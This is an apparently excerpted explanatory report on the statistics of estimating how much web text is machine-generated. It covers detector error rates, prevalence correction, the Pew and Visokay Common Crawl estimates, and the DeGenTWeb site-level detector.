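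This calculation assumes that repeated phrases stay as common in each kind of text as they were in the balanced collection, where roughly 17% of GPT-2's passages and 13% of the human ones contained one. But the method counts a phrase only if it occurs at least three times in the collection, so machine phrases become harder to find when there are fewer machine passages. If GPT-2 uses a phrase in 3 of every 16,000 passages on average, the phrase has a 58% chance of being counted in a collection with 16,000 GPT-2 passages, about as many as the researchers had. With 1,600 GPT-2 passages, the chance is 0.4%.

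The number of human passages would nearly double, so more human phrases would occur at least three times. The 7% estimate is therefore probably too high, and the repeated phrases might do no better than chance.

### Training on labels that are mostly wrong

For each classifier, Gallé and colleagues labelled about 60 passages with a repeated phrase as machine text and, if they had no known human text, 60 random passages as human. These are the expected numbers of GPT-2 passages in each group:

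| Prevalence | Among 60 labelled machine | Among 60 labelled human | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 7.6 points |
| 5% | 4 | 3 | 1.7 points |

At the lower prevalence, 95% of the human labels are correct, up from 50%, but 93% of the machine labels are wrong. Both labeled groups are then almost all human text, so the classifier has little difference to learn from.

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which a keyword picks out one group of documents and the other group is random. Let θ be the share of relevant documents in the keyword group and θ′ the share in the random group. For a classifier that ranks documents, and for certain symmetric measures of ranking error,

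expected error on the noisy labels = (θ − θ′) × expected error on the true labels + a constant

The constant doesn't depend on the classifier, so the best ranking for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. But as θ − θ′ shrinks, real differences between classifiers become harder to distinguish from chance. A difference of 1.7 points is about 4.5 times smaller than one of 7.6. Random error falls with the square root of the sample size, so training would need about 20 times as many examples to compensate.

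Text known to be human-written helps more when machine text is rare. If none of the passages labelled as human come from GPT-2, the difference at 5% prevalence is 6.7 points instead of 1.7. Old crawls can supply such text, although a classifier may then learn to separate old pages from new ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) adds that training a classifier to rank documents doesn't require knowing the shares of human and machine text in either group, but correcting its ordinary classification error does.

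The formula also assumes that the human passages in the machine group are typical of human writing, but every one of them contains a phrase that recurs in the collection. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes the same problem in datasets that a detector has selected. The same rule selects both the correct and the false examples, so they share features, and methods that assume random label errors can't remove the false ones. With 56 human passages among the 60 labelled as machine text, a classifier could easily learn to recognise human writing that contains stock phrases.

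### Correcting scores for a new class balance

Some detectors give the probability that a text is machine-generated. If a detector learned from equal halves of human and machine text and its probabilities are accurate, 90% of the texts it scores 0.9 will be machine-generated in a collection that is half machine text. The share will be lower in a collection with less machine text.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they train a diagnostic program on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out how to correct such a program without training it again. For a score p from a detector that learned from equal halves, the correction is

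corrected probability = πp ÷ [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)]

| Original score | At 0.5% prevalence | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 32% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 9% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 84% | 97% |

The correction keeps documents in the same order, so it can't make a detector better at separating human from machine text, but it does show where to put the threshold. At 5% prevalence, flagging only pages that are more likely than not to be machine-generated requires an uncorrected score above 0.95 rather than 0.5.

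It also assumes what *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls label shift, in which the share of each class changes but the documents within a class keep the same features. New language models and new kinds of web page break this assumption.

The more basic difficulty is that the formula contains π, which is what a person monitoring a corpus wants to find out. One option is to estimate π first from the share of documents flagged and the detector's error rates, with the same kind of subtraction that works for marker words. Saerens and colleagues propose another, which needs only the scores:

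1. Start by assuming that the new collection has the same machine share as the training data.
2. Correct every score for that share.
3. Average the corrected scores and use the result as the new estimate of the share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a detector scores every text either 0.9 or 0.1, and 14% of the texts in a new collection score 0.9. The first average is 21%. Correcting the scores for a machine share of 21% and averaging again gives 12%. The next two rounds give 9% and 8%, and the estimate eventually settles at 5%. This is correct if the scores are accurate, because 90% of the 5% of texts written by machines and 10% of the 95% written by humans would score 0.9, which adds up to 14% of the collection.

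Saerens and colleagues tested both options on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal halves. When the true share of one class was 10%, the repeated correction estimated 14.7% on average and the error-rate method 18.1%. The repeated correction still raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true share. But an estimate almost 5 points too high would be useless for finding machine text at a prevalence of 1%.

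Inaccurate probabilities make the estimate worse. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) simulated this by distorting a model's probabilities. The error in the estimated share grew with the distortion, especially when the model was underconfident, but the estimate stayed much closer to the truth than with no correction. The method also needs the class balance of the training data, which the vendor of a commercial detector may not publish. A document with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the prevalence. Binoculars scores aren't probabilities, so an analyst would first have to convert them using labelled examples.

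### Why a collection-level alarm can survive low precision

Low precision is a serious problem for anyone who wants to delete pages or accuse authors, but much less of one for anyone who only wants to know whether machine text has started to accumulate.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic with a program that predicts pneumonia from X-rays. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in one week in January it does so in 5%. The program hasn't changed, so the clinic can infer that the patients must have, even without knowing which predictions are correct.

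For a detector of machine text, the expected share of flagged pages is

flagged share = f + π(s − f)

If s and f stay constant, the flagged share changes if and only if the prevalence changes. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. The detector can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its verdicts carry some information about each class. With two classes, this requires only that s and f differ.

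A better detector notices a change sooner. Suppose that an analyst scores n pages and raises the alarm when the flagged share is three standard errors above f. Chance alone would set this off in about one crawl in 500 for 10,000 pages and a false-positive rate of 1%. The smallest prevalence that is expected to reach the alarm level is

smallest detectable prevalence = 3 × √[f(1 − f) ÷ n] ÷ (s − f)

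With 10,000 pages and a false-positive rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points. The detector flags about 100 pages when there is no machine text, and the alarm goes off at about 130, three standard errors higher. With a sensitivity of 72.5%, the prevalence at that point is 0.3 ÷ 0.715, or about 0.4%. The alarm is valid even though only 30 of the 130 flags are correct, a precision of about 23%.

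At the smallest detectable prevalence, 0.4%, the flagged share would reach the alarm level only about half the time. For the alarm to go off nine times out of ten, prevalence has to be about 0.6%. The calculation also treats f as known. If the analyst measured f on only 10,000 old pages, the smallest detectable prevalence rises to about 0.6%, because that measurement also has random error.

Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 pages lowers the smallest detectable prevalence only from 0.4% to 0.13%, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A higher false-positive rate raises the smallest detectable prevalence, to about 0.9% for 10,000 pages when the rate is 4.5%. Repeated phrases would be a very poor warning sign at that sample size. If they appear in 17% of machine passages and 13% of human ones, the prevalence would have to be more than 20% before 10,000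 passages showed a clear rise.

### Testing the alarm on .com pages

The Pew data allow a test on real pages because Bestvater and colleagues report the number of .com pages in each half-year and the share that Open Pangram flagged.

| Crawls | .com pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 29,366 | 1.09% |
| Second half of 2021 | 23,202 | 1.04% |
| First half of 2022 | 11,407 | 1.08% |
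| Second half of 2022 | 23,734 | 1.07% |
| First half of 2023 | 18,631 | 1.63% |
| Second half of 2023 | 12,047 | 2.76% |

The flagged share in the four half-years before 2023 differed by no more than 0.05 points, less than random sampling would usually produce, so there is no sign that the false-positive rate was drifting. OpenAI released ChatGPT near the end of the fourth half-year. In the next half-year, the flagged share rose by 0.56 points, about five standard errors of the difference between the two periods. Compared with all 87,709 pages from 2021 and 2022, the rise is more than six standard errors.

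The alarm would therefore have gone off in the first half of 2023. If the false-positive rate was still 1.07%, only about a third of the flags in that half-year were correct. Also assuming a sensitivity of 72.5%, about 0.8% of .com pages were machine-generated. By 2026 the detector was flagging 9.35% of .com pages. If it still wrongly flagged about 1% of human pages, roughly nine in ten of those flags were correct, without any improvement in the detector.

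A rise takes longer to detect in smaller groups of pages. On .org pages, the flagged share rose from 0.63% in late 2022 to 0.90% in early 2023, but with only 3,093 pages in the later period, this could easily be chance. The rise became clear in the second half of 2023, when the share reached 1.89%.

### False alarms

When a corpus starts with almost no machine text, an alarm needs a detector with a steady false-positive rate. If the detector starts to flag more human pages, the increase looks exactly like new machine text. A change in sensitivity only makes the warning earlier or later.

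A jump in flagged .edu pages in the same data is probably a false alarm. In the first half of 2024, Open Pangram flagged 1.70% of 1,180 .edu pages. That is about 20 pages, compared with the six predicted by the 2021 and 2022 rate, a gap of more than four standard errors. The share fell back to 0.57% in the second half of the year. Universities are unlikely to have published many machine-written pages and then removed them within months. More likely, one or two sites supplied several of the flagged pages, or the crawl included different kinds of .edu page.

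Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's false positives cluster within websites, perhaps because a site's template triggers the detector on every page. The usual standard error assumes that pages are independent, so this clustering makes it too small. Clustering alone doesn't explain the rise on .com pages. Even if it doubled the variance there, the gap between late 2022 and early 2023 would still be about 3.5 standard errors.

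A change in the mix of pages is harder to notice. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, but 28.5% of old pages that combine English with another language. In the sample that Visokay and colleagues used, these bilingual pages rose from 38% of the pages with any English in January 2019 to 41% in August 2026. Even with no machine text, that shift would raise the flagged share by about 0.7 percentage points, more than the whole rise on .com pages in early 2023.

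The .com rise is still hard to explain by a change in the mix of pages, because it happened within half a year and continued in every later period. Bestvater and colleagues report that Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, also shows the upward trend. An analyst who sees a single jump doesn't have this later evidence. The quickest check is to calculate the flagged share separately for each language, type of site and page length, and see whether it has risen within these groups or only in the total.

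### Collections that really are half machine text

The assumption that half of all text is machine-generated was unrealistic for the web of 2021, but it now fits some parts of the web. Graphite estimates that the machine-generated share of new English-language articles has been about 50% since early 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, however, its sample included only pages whose code marks them as articles.

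Someone who collects only new articles of this kind can use precision figures from balanced tests with little correction. With a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 99% of the flags would be correct. Most of the errors would be machine-generated articles that the detector missed. These would make up 22% of the unflagged articles when half of the collection is machine-generated, compared with 1.4% when only 5% is.

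## Estimating the true share from imperfect detectors

A detector flags some human pages and misses some machine-generated ones, so the flagged share is rarely the true share. The flagged share equals f + π(s − f), where π is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. An analyst who knows both error rates can solve this for the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

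Suppose that Open Pangram flags 25% of a set of English pages. If its false-positive rate is 4.5% and its sensitivity is 72.5%, the estimated share of machine-generated pages is (25 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 30%. This is 5 points above the flagged share because the missed machine-generated pages make up about 8% of the set and the wrongly flagged human pages only about 3%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it can return impossible values. If the false-positive rate in the example were 28.5%, the estimate would be −8%. An impossible value means that at least one input is wrong for this collection. The formula also fails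 when the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because the detector then flags the same share of pages whatever the prevalence.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one error rate at a time, for a collection with many flags and a collection with few.

| Error rates | Estimate if 25% flagged | Estimate if 6% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate 4.5%, sensitivity 72.5% | 30.1% | 2.2% |
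| False-positive rate 1% | 33.6% | 7.0% |
| False-positive rate 5.5% | 29.1% | 0.7% |
| Sensitivity 66% | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Sensitivity 100% | 21.5% | 1.6% |

When a detector flags 25% of pages, a one-point error in the flagged share moves the estimate of the true share by 1.5 points. A one-point error in the false-positive rate moves it by 1 point, and a one-point error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.4 points. But analysts usually know the sensitivity far less well. Open Pangram's sensitivity to text with any machine involvement ran from 66% to 100% on the English benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, a difference that moves the estimate by 12 points.

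When a detector flags few items, the estimated share depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Epidemiologists faced this problem in a 2020 survey of 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, of whom 1.5% tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. The test's false-positive rate was estimated at about 0.5%, based on roughly two errors among 401 people known to be uninfected. If the real rate had been 1.5%, a sample of that size would still have produced two or fewer errors about 6% of the time, and every positive in the survey could have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data can't rule out a prevalence of zero. In *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), the distribution of plausible values has a second peak at zero, which standard approximations of the error miss.

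The standard error of a corrected estimate therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/r] ÷ (s − f)

Here p is the flagged share among n pages, m is the number of known machine texts used to estimate the sensitivity, and r is the number of known human texts used to estimate the false-positive rate. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to data on 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom tested positive for HIV. It lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the last term, because the false-positive rate was estimated from 32 people. The usual 95% interval would run from −5% to 10%. Such results are one reason Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence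 estimation under misclassification*. Most of the alternatives the paper compares treat the error rates as known.

For web pages, the same formula gives a standard error of only 0.7 points in the 30% example, with 10,000 pages, about 3,300 machine texts and more than a million old human pages. But the formula assumes that the benchmark texts resemble the machine-generated pages in the crawl. If they don't, the true error may be larger, and adding more benchmark texts of the same kind won't reduce it.

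The error rates also have to be right for each group of documents. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) examined computer science papers in the online archive arXiv, which had stopped accepting unpublished review papers because so many seemed machine-generated. They used the word-frequency estimator of Liang and colleagues, first testing it on papers from 2020 to 2022. It attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models, so the estimated machine-generated share would have been about 11 percentage points higher for review papers even if nobody had used a chatbot.

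After a separate correction for each group, the 2025 estimates were 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for the rest. Pangram, a commercial detector that flagged none of the old papers, gave 43.3% and 23.3%. Testing on old documents measures how often a method raises false alarms but not how much machine-generated text it misses, so two methods can both pass that test and still differ by 15 points.

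### Sampling five million pages

Visokay and colleagues apply this kind of correction to Common Crawl. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains (registered site names, such as example.com) across all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. A page counted only if their software could extract at least 500 characters of main text.

A simple random sample would have contained few pages from small but important groups, such as the best-connected domains. The researchers therefore ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, a score based on links in which a link from a widely linked domain counts more than one from an obscure domain. They split the ranking into six tiers, took every domain in the top tier, sampled domains from the other five to reach about 20,000 per crawl, and picked pages at random within each domain.

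The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two lowest tiers together hold 99% of all domains, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. The sample deliberately over-represents well-linked domains, so the researchers weight the results by the number of eligible pages of each kind in the crawl.

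Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored pages containing any English. The two detectors work differently, so the researchers expected them to make different mistakes.

### How a 1% error rate became 28.5%

The researchers set each detector's English threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. Then they ran the detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022. These results are for English-only pages, except for one row, which covers pages that combine English and another language.

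| Old pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Top PageRank tier | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Pangram tested the same open model on its own set of 2,038 human texts and reports a false-positive rate of 0.0%. Test sets of this kind contain clean reviews, stories and news articles, whereas web pages contain navigation text, product lists and other text that the extraction software fails to remove.

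The bilingual figure probably has a different cause. Common Crawl's language tags cover the whole page, including menus and footers, so a German page with an English footer can count as bilingual. Visokay and colleagues scored such pages at the English threshold, and the model card for Open Pangram (*editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*) lists English as its only language.

The 4.5% is an average over the sampled pages, which over-represent top-tier domains. Weighting each tier's rate by that tier's share of all eligible pages lowers the estimate to about 3.2%, assuming English-only pages are spread across the tiers like other pages.

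These flagged pages might actually have been early machine text, so the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged none of the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Any GPT-2 or GPT-3 text in the old crawls would make the false-positive rate look too high and the final estimate slightly too low.

### What the detectors miss

Sensitivity has to be measured on labelled machine text, since old crawls can't provide it. Leaving out benchmarks that overlap with a detector's training data lowered Open Pangram's measured sensitivity to fully machine-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have made the estimated prevalence about a fifth too low.

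Outside English, Open Pangram's sensitivity is 36.3%. Pangram 4 detected about twice as many of the same texts, so the low figure must be due mainly to the open model, which its developer trained for English. The researchers had to apply this figure to every language other than English, including the many with no validation texts, and they warn that it doesn't describe any particular language.

When a detector's sensitivity is low, an error in measuring it also has a larger effect on the corrected share. If a detector with no false positives flags 6% of pages, the estimated prevalence is 17% at a sensitivity of 36.3%, but 12% at a sensitivity of 50%.

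### The mixture equation

Two detectors give four possible outcomes for each page, which contain more information than a single flagged share. Let s₁ and f₁ be Open Pangram's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and s₂ and f₂ those of Binoculars. If the detectors' errors are independent, then

P(both flag) = π × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂

P(only Open Pangram flags) = π × s₁ × (1 − s₂) + (1 − π) × f₁ × (1 − f₂)

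and the other two outcomes follow the same pattern. In each line, the left half covers machine-generated pages and the right half human ones. This mixture is the core of the model that Visokay and colleagues fitted. Here is what it predicts for a prevalence of 30%, with Open Pangram at 72.5% and 4.5%, and Binoculars at 72.7% and 3.0%:

| Outcome | Share of all pages | Machine-generated share within it |
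|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 15.9% | 99% |
| Only Open Pangram flags | 9.0% | 66% |
| Only Binoculars flags | 8.0% | 75% |
| Neither flags | 67.1% | 3% |

Fitting the model reverses this calculation. The software searches for the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce the observed shares.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if a mistake by one detector doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. This holds almost exactly on human text. Among 1.77 million old pages with English, both detectors flagged 5,278, and independent errors would have produced 5,422. The results overlap more on machine text. Both detectors flagged 1,670 of the 2,891 machine texts in the RAID benchmark, instead of the expected 1,512, because a text that is easy for one detector tends to be easy for the other. When neither detector flags a page, the model therefore gives that too much weight as evidence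 of a human writer. The researchers expect this to make their estimate somewhat too low, but haven't calculated by how much. They left Pangram 4 out of the model because its errors overlapped much more with Open Pangram's.

The researchers don't fit one prevalence for the whole web. They divide pages into 394 groups by language, length, PageRank tier and type of domain, and build up the log-odds of machine text in each group from separate effects:

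log[π ÷ (1 − π)] = baseline + language + length + tier + domain type + change over time

The model is hierarchical, so the estimate for a group with few pages also draws on data from groups that share its language or domain type, which makes it less noisy. False-positive rates also vary by group. Sensitivity varies only by detector and between English and non-English pages, because no benchmark is detailed enough to support a finer breakdown. Both rates can change once, after the end of 2021.

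To account for the uncertainty in these quantities, the software draws 8,000 complete sets of values for them, with more plausible sets drawn more often. Each set gives an estimate of the prevalence for August 2026, and the published interval spans the middle 95% of these estimates. Unlike the interval in the HIV example, it can't go below zero.

### Where machine text is most common

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share generated or edited by a model | 95% interval |
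|---|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 23.6% | 22.9–24.4% |
| English only | 32.8% | 32.2–33.4% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 19.3–21.0% |
| No English | 17.0% | 15.4–18.4% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% | 11.2–11.9% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% | 26.5–28.4% |
| .com | 29.5% | 28.7–30.2% |
| .org | 14.6% | |
| .edu | 6.1% | |
| .gov | 5.8% | |

Overall growth sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 points a year after January 2025. It rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year on English-only pages, but only from 3.7 to 4.8 on pages with no English.

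Differences between domains could simply reflect the kinds of page they host. A .com page, for example, is more likely to be in English than the average page. When Visokay and colleagues gave every type of domain the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 points, so most of it is a real difference between comparable pages. The adjusted .gov figure is weak, however, because the kinds of page found on .gov cover only 22.5% of that mix, and the model had to predict the rest. The gap between the most and least central domains barely changed after the same adjustment.

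The two least central tiers account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, largely because they hold 70.5% of the pages. With the mix of tiers held fixed, prevalence rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and 16 in the other four.

The estimated machine-generated share is 30.2% for pages with at least 300 words and 15.2% for pages under 150 words. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because the model uses the same sensitivity for every length, while detectors generally catch a larger share of machine text in longer documents.

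### How firm is the 24%?

The published interval is only 1.5 points wide, which is too narrow to describe what anyone knows about the web. It covers the uncertainty within one model, and other reasonable models give other answers. The paper's appendix reports 16 alternatives:

- In the 14 that let the error rates shift after 2021 and let prevalence change over time, the August 2026 share was between 22.3% and 24.2%.
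- With error rates fixed at their old values, it was 27.7%. This fitted the data much worse.
- With no change in prevalence over time, it was 5.2%. This fitted far worse still, because the detector would have to be worse than chance on English pages.

The estimated share for English-only pages stays close to 33% whether or not the error rates can shift. Nearly all of the difference between 23.6% and 27.7% comes from bilingual pages, where the estimate rises from 20.2% to 27.8%, and pages with no English, where it rises from 17.0% to 22.3%. Open Pangram performs worst on these two groups.

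A separate pilot on a smaller sample is more worrying. The researchers let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the final share ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Estimated prevalence even fell towards the end. They couldn't tell from the data whether this model or one with a single shift was right. More flags on recent pages can mean more machine text or more mistakes, and telling these apart without labelled recent pages requires an assumption. The researchers acknowledge that their final level depends on the false-positive rate having changed just once. The speed-up from 4.6 to 8.1 points a year depends on the same assumption.

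Binoculars contributed very little to the estimate. In the example with benchmark error rates, it also flags 64% of the pages that Open Pangram flags, but in the most recent crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of them. Either Binoculars misses most of the machine-generated text on real pages, or most of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. If Binoculars detected 34% of pages with machine-generated text, as it did on texts that people wrote together with a model, only about 16% to 32% of Open Pangram's flags could be correct.

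The fitted model instead concludes that Binoculars is close to useless on web pages, with a sensitivity that works out at about 18% after 2021. That is probably right. On a benchmark of essays and scientific texts, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which a model had written more than three-quarters of the text. Bestvater and colleagues also checked seven crawls with the commercial Pangram 3.3, which flags very few old pages, and its totals were reasonably close to Open Pangram's. If most of Open Pangram's recent flags were mistakes, the commercial detector should have produced a much lower total. This argument leans on two products from one company, though, and their errors overlap. (Pangram also gave Visokay and colleagues research credits. They report that it had no say in the research and didn't review the paper before release.)

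The final estimate also uses a different sensitivity from the 72.5% measured on the benchmarks. The appendix gives the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate for each group, and it is 97 points in the best group, so Open Pangram's fitted sensitivity on English must start at 97% or more. The shift after 2021 lowers it to about 93%. At that sensitivity, the model's estimated share of 32.8% for English-only pages implies that the detector flagged about a third of them. With a sensitivity of 72.5%, the simple formula would give a share of about 43% from the same flag rate.

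The higher sensitivity is plausible because many RAID texts come from old models or were altered to fool detectors, while most people who publish chatbot text neither use old models nor make such changes. But nobody has measured the sensitivity on real pages. If Open Pangram misses more machine-generated text than assumed, the English figure is too low.

The estimate for December 2021 is 1.9%, although the true share must have been close to zero, so the rise since then, 21.7 points, is slightly more reliable than the level. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the model treats pages on the same site as independent after accounting for their group, when one owner's habits may affect them all.

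Running Pangram 4 on recent pages would be a direct check. Visokay and colleagues paid to run it only on old crawls and benchmarks. It flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, so if it flagged 20% of 5,000 pages from August 2026, nearly all the flags would be correct unless its false-positive rate had risen enormously. The results would give a minimum for the prevalence without requiring Open Pangram's false-positive rate or a prior on how that rate drifts.

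### Why Pew's figure is only 10%

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing on 10% of English pages in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. A month's growth accounts for less than 1 percentage point of the gap.

Minimum length accounts for the largest part of the gap between the two estimates. Pew stated no minimum. If the 42% of pages that have less than 500 characters of main text contained no machine text, 32.8% of the eligible pages would be 19% of all pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but Pew's 10% is below it.

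Correcting for detector errors changes the estimates surprisingly little. At a fitted sensitivity of about 93%, missed pages and false positives nearly cancel, so the corrected English figure is about the same as the flagged share. The same correction, with a false-positive rate of 1%, gives a Pew figure of 9.8%. Even a sensitivity of 72.5% would raise it only to 12.6%.

The two studies' estimates still differ, at 19% and 10% to 13%. In the weighted calculation above, Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 3.2% of eligible English-only pages from before ChatGPT, or 1.9% of all such pages if it would have flagged none of the short ones. In the Pew sample, it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The detector flagged roughly twice the share of pages in one study as in the other, both before ChatGPT and in 2026. A difference in how the studies used the detector could explain this, while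 a difference in which sites they sampled wouldn't easily do so.

Bestvater and colleagues flagged pages scoring 0.2 or more, a threshold they chose to match the commercial Pangram, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs on benchmark texts. A lower threshold would flag more lightly edited pages and more human ones, but it would barely change the count of fully machine-written pages, because they score far above either threshold. The difference in thresholds could explain the whole gap only if about half of the flagged pages were lightly edited.

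The text also differs, since the files in the Pew study can include menus and cookie notices, which may lower a machine-generated page's score. Pangram trained the open model on passages of at most 1,024 tokens. If the scoring software cuts off longer texts at that length, a long menu at the top of a page could leave little room for the article.

Counting bilingual pages as English would also narrow the gap, since it lowers the 19% to 16%. But Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old bilingual pages. If the Pew sample had contained many such pages, scored the same way, it would have shown far more than 1% false positives.

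The figures by type of domain don't fit any of these explanations well. The Pew column covers English pages from January to July 2026, and the other column covers pages in all languages in August.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues | Visokay and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.35% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| .org | 4.59% | 14.6% | 3.2 |
| .edu | 1.03% | 6.1% | 5.9 |
| .gov | 0.76% | 5.8% | 7.6 |

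A difference in minimum length or menus should shrink all four rows by similar factors, unless university and government pages are unusually short or have unusually long menus. The Pew figures for .edu and .gov rest on only about 16 and 5 flagged pages, but even the upper ends of their 95% intervals are below 2%. Leftover false positives in the model don't explain the gap either, because the increases since December 2021 also differ. Visokay and colleagues estimate a rise of 4.9 points on .edu and 4.0 on .gov, while the Pew figures have risen by about half a point.

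The 33% estimate is closer to the relevant number for a corpus builder who keeps only pages with a reasonable amount of main text, though the doubts about sensitivity still apply. The 10% estimate better reflects how often Open Pangram flags a random English page from the crawl, with menus and other surrounding text included. To find out why the two studies still differ after allowing for length, someone could score a few thousand English pages from one crawl twice, once with each study's choice of text and threshold.

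## Websites written mostly by machine and their place in search results

Estimates of how many pages are machine-generated don't show whether those pages are scattered across millions of websites or concentrated on sites that contain little else. The difference matters for search engines because they evaluate whole sites as well as single pages. It also matters for corpus builders, who can leave out a whole site far more easily than they can check each of its pages. A machine-dominated site is one whose informational prose, such as articles, guides and product descriptions, is mostly machine-generated. DeGenTWeb, a system built by He, Govindan and two colleagues, finds such sites with a free detector.

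### Fifteen pages and nine numbers

DeGenTWeb judges a site in four steps:

1. It collects pages from the site and extracts the main text of each, leaving out menus, sidebars and footers.
2. It drops pages that aren't in English, that have fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) or that consist mostly of lists, fragments and repeated phrases. It also drops pages that share more than half of their text with other pages on the site.
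3. It scores 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars, the detector that divides a text's perplexity by the level expected for its subject. Low scores indicate machine text.
4. It works out the nine deciles of the 15 scores, which are the values that 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fall below. A small classifier turns these nine numbers into a verdict.

Deciles keep information that an average loses. Suppose every page on one site scores 0.90, while another site has seven pages that score 0.75 and eight that score 1.03. Both sites average 0.90, but the first site's deciles are all 0.90, while the second site has four at 0.75 and five at 1.03. The second pattern would fit a site where a program wrote about half of the pages.

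The classifier, a linear support vector machine, multiplies each decile by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and uses the sign of the total to decide whether to flag the site as mostly machine-written. It has only ten numbers to learn, too few to memorise hundreds of training sites.

Judging a site by several pages also makes up for mistakes on individual pages. With a single threshold, Binoculars recognises 87.0% of the pages on machine-dominated test sites. If its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss about one site in 4,500. The real system misses about one in 67, probably because pages on the same site share a generator, a subject and a template, so if one is hard to recognise, the others tend to be too.

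### Tests on sites of known origin

He and Govindan took 10,000 sites from Common Crawl's October 2014 crawl as examples of human-written sites. They made machine versions of 1,172 of them. A language model described each page in 50 to 100 words, and the same model, given only that description, wrote new main text to go between the original menus and footers. They used eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

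They trained the classifier on a random half of these sites, tested it on the other half and repeated this 30 times. The table gives the 90th-percentile error rates across these trials.

| Pages used | Human sites wrongly flagged | Machine sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 English pages of any kind | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 pages with at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| 15 pages that are also prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
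| 15 pages that are also mostly unique text | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| One page that passes all the filters | 0.70% | 15.2% |

The final version of DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged about 6 of 5,000 human-written sites and missed about 9 of 586 machine-written ones. Choosing suitable pages helped about as much as scoring more of them. In April 2025, He and Govindan made 84 sites with Wix and B12, two commercial website builders that generate the text. DeGenTWeb usually missed no more than one site from each builder. As intended, it flagged few sites whose human-written text a model had only polished, between one and three of 328.

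Averaging can't correct an error that affects a whole site. DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged htmlbible.com because language models have practically memorised the Bible. It also wrongly flagged one of HP's shopping sites because the extraction software had kept the disclaimers in the page footers.

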